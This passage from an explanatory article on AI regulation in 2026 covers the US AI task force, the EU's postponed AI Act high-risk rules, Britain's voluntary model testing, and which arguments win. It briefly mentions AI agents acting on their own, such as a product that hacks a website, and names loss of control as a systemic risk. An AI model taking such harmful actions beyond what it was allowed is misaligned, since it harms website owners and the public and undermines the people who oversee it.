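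Clayton has gone further in interviews. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, he said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. This rejects the excuse that an AI agent acted on its own. But no law requires AI companies to report anything to him, and his task force is considering whether to recommend one.

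### Europe postpones, Britain waits

The European Union adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024 and has since delayed part of it. The act puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, The National Law Review reported in July.

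Supporters of the delay argued that European companies were already falling behind American and Chinese ones. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned of this in an influential 2024 report, and the European Commission has promised to make Europe "a global leader" in AI. This is a milder version of the race argument, about prosperity instead of military dominance. The delay also had a practical reason. The technical standards for compliance were late, so companies would have had to guess how to comply by the original date.

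The EU did not delay its powers over general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model's developer must assess and reduce that risk, which can include loss of control, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order its developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

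The competitiveness argument delayed the high-risk rules but not the rules for the largest models, probably because of who bears the costs. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers, while only a handful of companies, most of them American, train the largest models. People rejected by a biased hiring system will therefore have to wait for protection, which is the reverse of what many AI ethics critics would want, although the delay was caused by compliance costs and not by talk of extinction.

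Britain has done more testing than legislating. It held the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, and the Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. That month the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute has no legal power to require tests, so it relies on companies' agreement to test frontier models. The government's update on AI in September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for comprehensive legislation and a single regulator.

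Britain has no frontier developer of its own on the scale of OpenAI, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British law might lead companies to delay releasing models in Britain, but it would do little to slow them elsewhere. That gives ministers a reason to prefer voluntary testing agreements to legal powers. The risk is that a company that can refuse a test is most likely to do so when it expects to fail.

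### Which arguments win, and where

The race argument has blocked or weakened binding rules mainly where a few people could make the decision. Trump revoked Biden's order with only his own signature, and the White House opposed Fiefia's bill with a letter to one state senator. The argument did badly in the US Senate in July 2025, where senators had to answer to governors, parents and musicians who saw little gain for themselves in beating China. It influences whom governments restrain more than whether they act. Hawks have also used it to obtain export controls on chips, which are some of the strictest rules on the whole industry.

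Legislators have mostly responded to fears of catastrophe by requiring AI developers to publish information, file reports and submit to audits. The RAISE Act originally included a ban on releasing dangerous models but ended as a disclosure law. Such requirements place little burden on developers, and people can support them without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. They are useful even to someone who thinks the risk is small but wants to confirm it. The European power to withdraw a model is an exception, as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would be. However, such powers depend on officials being willing to use them. To issue an order under the FRONTIER Act, Trump's commerce secretary would have to declare a catastrophe imminent while the president was insisting that America must not slow down.

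Governments seem to respond faster to incidents than to arguments. Safety advocates had asked for federal incident reporting for years, and 20 useless visa applications put it at the top of the task force's agenda within days. But three agencies must already have been working on their guidance, since they couldn't have written it overnight. Almost five months after the far more serious attack on Hugging Face, the federal government had imposed no new duties in response. Members introduced the FRONTIER Act a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the bill grew out of the draft from June. California passed SB 53 without any comparable incident. An incident helps most when someone has already written a rule that officials can adopt without a vote, which is why the quickest responses of 2026 were voluntary.
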